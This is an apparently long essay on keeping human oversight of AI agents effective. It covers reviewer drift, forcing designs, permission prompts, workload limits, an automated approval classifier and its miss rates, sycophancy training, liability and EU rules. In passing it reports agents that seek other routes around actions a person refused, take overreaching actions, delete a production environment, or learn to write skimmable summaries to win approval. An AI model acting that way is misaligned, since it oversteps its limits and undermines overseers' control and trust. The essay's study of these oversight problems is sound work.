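*Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) proposes monitoring patterns across a whole organisation without tracking individual users. These patterns might include a sudden rise in AI output or the same AI-written structure appearing in unrelated documents. People would then interpret them. The framework is untested, and repeated wording might mean that people have stopped thinking for themselves or, equally, that they have found a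 good template.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals among those that AI agents submit for important decisions, and counting how many the people in charge reject. An organisation could test its values in the same way by planting a proposal that saves money at the expense of something it says it cares about. Managers would believe the choice was real, so their decisions would reveal more than their stated values. However, Pistillo and colleagues designed the test to detect rubber-stamping, and nobody seems to have tried it for value erosion.

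### When the measure becomes a target

Any of these measures can become unreliable once people's pay or reputation depends on it. Reviewers who need more comments can write trivial ones, and those who need longer review times can leave the review open while they do something else. If managers demand more rejections, reviewers can reject harmless actions. OpenAI had a similar problem with users' ratings of GPT-4o.

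Airport screeners already have good reason to learn what the images inserted to test them look like. European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold on these images, and Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalise people for their scores. Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers how their own approval rates change, alongside data on later defects. Without the defect data, a reviewer could bring her rate back to normal by rejecting a few changes at random.

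Bodkin and colleagues propose keeping audit results out of performance reviews, so that people have less reason to hide what they don't understand. But they would also stop work on anything that fails an audit, which gives the whole team a reason to prepare for it.

A second measure that people can't easily prepare for helps reveal gaming. Airports run covert tests with real objects, and a software team could have an outsider check a random sample of approved work for errors. If the team catches more planted errors each quarter but the outsider still finds as many real ones, the reviewers have probably become better at recognising the planted ones.

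## How to counteract drift, and what has been shown to work

Suppose the software team's chart shows in month 7 that its reviewers are catching fewer planted errors. The team could change how its reviewers work, how many requests reach them or how the agent behaves. It has less control over its competitors, and the deadline pressure they create may undo all of these changes. Researchers have tested some remedies in controlled experiments, but often for only minutes, so a remedy that worked may still wear off over months.

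### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who see an AI system's answer first may only look for reasons to accept it. Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make them think before they can accept it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three of them on 199 people, in sessions of about 15 minutes. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right for 75% of the meals. In the ordinary designs, people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. In the first forcing design, they had to decide before seeing the advice and could then revise their choice. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

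| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice, though people without AI still did much better on the meals where the advice was wrong. The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than the other two. The reduction in people following wrong advice was not statistically significant on a stricter measure that also counted which replacement they chose.

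Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy barely changed. People must therefore have done slightly worse on the other meals, getting about 67% right instead of 72%. If both effects stayed the same size, forcing would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about 21% of the time (5/24). For an agent that is wrong once in 100 actions, forcing would be worthwhile only if accepting a bad action did at least 26 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. These figures are rough, but they suggest that forcing is worth using for commands that could delete a customer database and not for formatting changes.

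Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot designs, cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and a third got no extra questions. The group that identified assumptions accepted flawed work less often than the group that considered a changed step, but not significantly less often than the group with no extra questions. The difference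 may therefore have arisen because considering a changed step made people accept more flawed work, not because identifying assumptions made them accept less. After statistical adjustment, the group that identified assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group with no extra questions.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may also lower accuracy when the AI is very good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial on diagnosis, clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they used it as a second opinion, and 75% without AI. The AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point difference between the two groups with AI could be chance, but on final diagnoses and next steps the clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better. Clinicians who commit first may stick to a worse answer. However, average scores don't show which group would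 be better at catching a rare mistake by the AI.

Users may also resist forcing designs. Participants in the meal experiment found these designs more complex, and the people who liked a system most tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that designed its product around users' ratings could remove the safeguard.

Warnings require less effort from users. Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in a medical setting for *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In the first, they described the AI's error rate to participants as either its accuracy or its risk of error. (For example, "90% accurate" and "wrong one time in ten" give the same information.) Emphasising the risk limited the AI's influence more. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions did not prevent automation bias, so the benefit of warnings may depend on the wording, or fade as people watch the system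 get things right.

### Routines and unaided practice

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose simple routines for four moments in a person's use of AI.

| Moment | What prompts the routine | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | The task may have real consequences | Decides whether the AI is a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner, and plans to consult an independent source |
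| During the conversation | She feels very confident, or the answer seems unusually smooth | Asks for the strongest counterargument, or for the same content in a different style |
| Over days or weeks | She keeps rephrasing one question, or a weekly review is due | Pauses, or asks for alternatives and for reasons her framing might mislead her |
| Before acting | She is ready to act and checking seems unnecessary | Makes an independent check in proportion to the stakes, or waits |

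These routines are still proposals, and Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call for experiments on them, including on whether their effects wear off with repeated use. Some of the prompts may fail just when people need them, because drift changes the feelings that are supposed to trigger them. A developer who has come to believe that passing the tests makes code safe won't feel overconfident when the tests pass. Fixed prompts, such as a review every Friday or a check before any command that touches customer data, don't depend on her noticing a feeling.

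People can also put a routine into an AI system's standing instructions, for example by asking it to always play devil's advocate. This saves effort, but if every reply includes an objection, people could start skimming the objections, as they can with permission prompts.

Routines can't replace the skill needed to carry out a check. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that people regularly work without AI, or rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of their work. The evidence for this is indirect. After the Polish doctors began using AI, they found fewer adenomas without it than they had before, and the developers who learned Trio without an assistant did better on debugging questions. But neither study tested scheduled practice, so they don't show whether a day a month would be enough. The Norwegian trial suggests that some experienced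 people may need very little practice.

If a developer works without AI on one day in twenty and gets half as much done that day, her output falls by 2.5%. This loss shows up in every quarter's figures, but the benefit may appear only when the AI fails, so practice sessions are easy to cancel in a busy week. An organisation should make sure it can tell whether they take place, which the American aviation regulator did not do for hand flying.

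### Fewer and clearer requests

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi treat experts' attention as scarce. They propose that organisations specify what an agent may do without asking, group related actions so that people can review them together, and have machines check whatever needs no judgement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It advises relaxing approval requirements only as an agent proves reliable, similar to what the second imaginary team did after inspecting 200 actions.

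Users also have to be able to understand the remaining requests. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompts contained too little information for an informed decision. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

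Refusing should also be as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A prompt that needs one click to approve but a written explanation to refuse may therefore encourage approval.

People do not necessarily answer permission requests more carefully when they get fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to allow or refuse every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and asked the participant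 about the rest, including all seven that overreached. A third group first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Decided on every action | AI model chose what to ask | Wrote standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
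| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules settled few decisions in advance, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules, people had explicitly approved 133. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already protected themselves, but the experiment didn't test why they approved more.

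The sessions took about 11 minutes, so people had little time to develop the approval fatigue that a shorter list of requests could relieve. Nothing real was at stake, and Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with standing rules, which weakens the comparison. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that people will protect themselves well once they can write their own rules.

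People who carefully review each action an agent proposes can still miss what the actions will do together. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* describes an agent that deleted and recreated a production environment to fix a specific problem, causing a thirteen-hour outage. The article points out that a record of 47 approvals may show nothing about where they lead. Refusals have a similar weakness, because agents often look for another way to do what a person has just refused, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes. People would have a more meaningful choice if they were asked to approve the intended result and its possible side effects instead of 47 commands.

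### Limits on one person's workload

The case for limiting how many agents one person oversees is based more on arithmetic than on experiments. Suppose each agent makes six requests an hour that need real judgement, and each request takes two minutes to consider. Five agents would fill the person's hour, but requests would be delayed even with fewer agents because they arrive at random times. In the simplest queueing model, a request waits 3 minutes on average with three agents and 8 minutes with four, while with five the backlog keeps growing.

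If she spends one minute on each request instead of two, the average wait with five agents falls to one minute. Her manager sees the delays disappear, but not the worse decisions. A limit of three agents would remove much of the temptation to rush. But a company could get around it by giving each agent more to do, so limiting the number of serious requests per hour would be better. Either limit costs money, because agents have to wait or the company has to employ more reviewers.

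Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also propose enforced breaks, and shifts that spread long or high-stakes tasks across several people. These measures work even when a tired reviewer no longer notices her fatigue, but they do little about learned trust. The paper's proposals on roles address that better: reviewers should not benefit from the output they approve, and managers should drop targets that reward volume over scrutiny.

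Managers can't just announce such changes, because their rules take effect only as far as they enter everyday practice, which depends heavily on informal conventions (Herrmann, 2026, *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*). If senior developers approve everything in seconds, a new colleague will probably copy them whatever the policy requires.

### Automated approval

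Automated approval reduces the need for human attention by having a machine decide most requests. In Anthropic's auto mode, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. Anthropic reported that in an early test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions and wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly have been between about 9% and 30%.

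In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. A person's careless approval can therefore make a bad decision more likely even after the classifier takes over the decisions.

Anthropic later improved the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that attacked it with artificial examples. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, though the 7% isn't comparable with the earlier 17% because the attacks were artificial. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The classifier also caught far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 paid testers did.

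Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But these rates depend on how many sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which involved such harm. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 in auto mode, including all six harmful ones in each, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

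The main objection to automated approval is that it removes the practice human reviewers need. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. A person who has approved nothing for weeks may then have to judge the most difficult actions. Bainbridge described this problem in automated factories. The objection is weaker for people who used to approve almost everything unread, since they were getting little practice. For careful reviewers, a team could keep the automated check but send them a random sample of actions, including some planted errors. That would preserve some practice and measure their attention, but it would also interrupt them sometimes.

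### Training on more than immediate approval

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that tired reviewers' approvals can also become training data. If training treats every approval as a success, an agent may learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. They recommend checking approvals against independent measures of how well people oversee the system.

A company can also give users' immediate ratings less weight, or ask for ratings later. In the earlier example with invented scores, a flattering answer outscored a frank one when user approval had 40% of the weight. Suppose the company asks again after a month, when users have seen how the advice turned out, and they rate the frank answer 0.7 and the flattering one 0.4. With the same weights, the frank answer now scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.52. Later ratings can still mislead, as Alice's contentment with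 fast food showed, but they give people time to notice some kinds of harm.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, gives some evidence that training can reduce sycophancy. The company scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On its test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less for paying users.

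This is good evidence that a company can reduce the flattery it measures. It is weaker evidence that the training signal caused the reduction, because much else about the model had changed. A model trained on a sycophancy score may learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the score detects. The benefit to users might be modest, because Ibrahim and colleagues found small differences between flattering and neutral chatbots. Many people prefer the flattering kind, so a company that reduces flattery may lose customers to one that doesn't.

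### Outside review, published reasons and liability

Slower reviews, limits on agents and franker chatbots all cost money that a competitor can save. Outside review can offset some of this disadvantage by showing customers which companies are careful. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic shows that a reviewer with access to private data can challenge a company's own assessment. But Anthropic had agreed to that access, and the companies that most need review may be the least willing to allow it.

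California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI models to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and protects employees who report dangers.

Requiring companies to give reasons for changing a commitment makes it harder for them to loosen it unnoticed, but they can still loosen it openly. Anthropic published reasons for its revisions before any law required it to, and still dropped its pause commitment. Companies also tend to justify each new version by comparing it with the previous one, as happened with the MD-80's greasing interval. They could counter this by also comparing each revision with the first version.

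Liability makes a firm pay for more of the harm it causes. In the two-firm game, checking became the better choice once a firm's own share of the damage exceeded 5. In practice, a firm may try to pass the blame to whoever clicked "approve". SiliconANGLE (2026) lists "accountability laundering" among the problems with human oversight. If courts treated every click as informed consent, firms would have a reason to ask for more approvals without making them more meaningful. Liability would encourage better oversight only if courts considered whether the person had enough time, information and authority to refuse.

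If enforced, a rule that binds every firm could remove the advantage of skipping checks. Congress had not passed such a rule for frontier AI by December 4, 2026, when Transformer described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for some harm their models cause to third parties.

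### The European duty to oversee, and its critics

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The high-risk category covers certain systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and border control, so the imaginary team's coding agent would probably fall outside it.

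These duties do not apply yet, so nobody can judge the effect of Article 14 from experience. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that postponed them came into force on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date is December 2, 2027 for the uses just mentioned, and 2028 for some other systems. Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* cites unfinished technical standards and official guidelines as a practical reason for the delay.

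Making people aware of automation bias is also a modest goal, since they can know about it and still accept wrong advice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi complain that official frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether they can realistically do it at every decision. If a bank required one employee to review 400 automated loan decisions in an eight-hour day, she would have 72 seconds for each, even without breaks. She could click through all 400 without assessing them, and the bank's records would still show human oversight of every decision.

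A formal duty can therefore produce the routine approval it is meant to prevent. SiliconANGLE calls this the "checkbox problem", in which oversight means checking compliance boxes instead of having meaningful control. Routine approval can be worse than having no reviewer if the record reassures managers and regulators who would otherwise have looked for another safeguard. Anthropic made a similar argument when it advised policymakers not to require approval of every action, although it also benefits from fewer interruptions.

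The objection is strongest against rules that count approvals. A regulator could instead require the bank to show that its reviewers catch a set share of planted errors without rejecting too many sound decisions. The bank would then have a reason to reduce reviewers' caseloads, improve the information on their screens or replace manual review with something that works better. The reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors, as airport screeners may have done, so the regulator would also need to check a random sample of real decisions.
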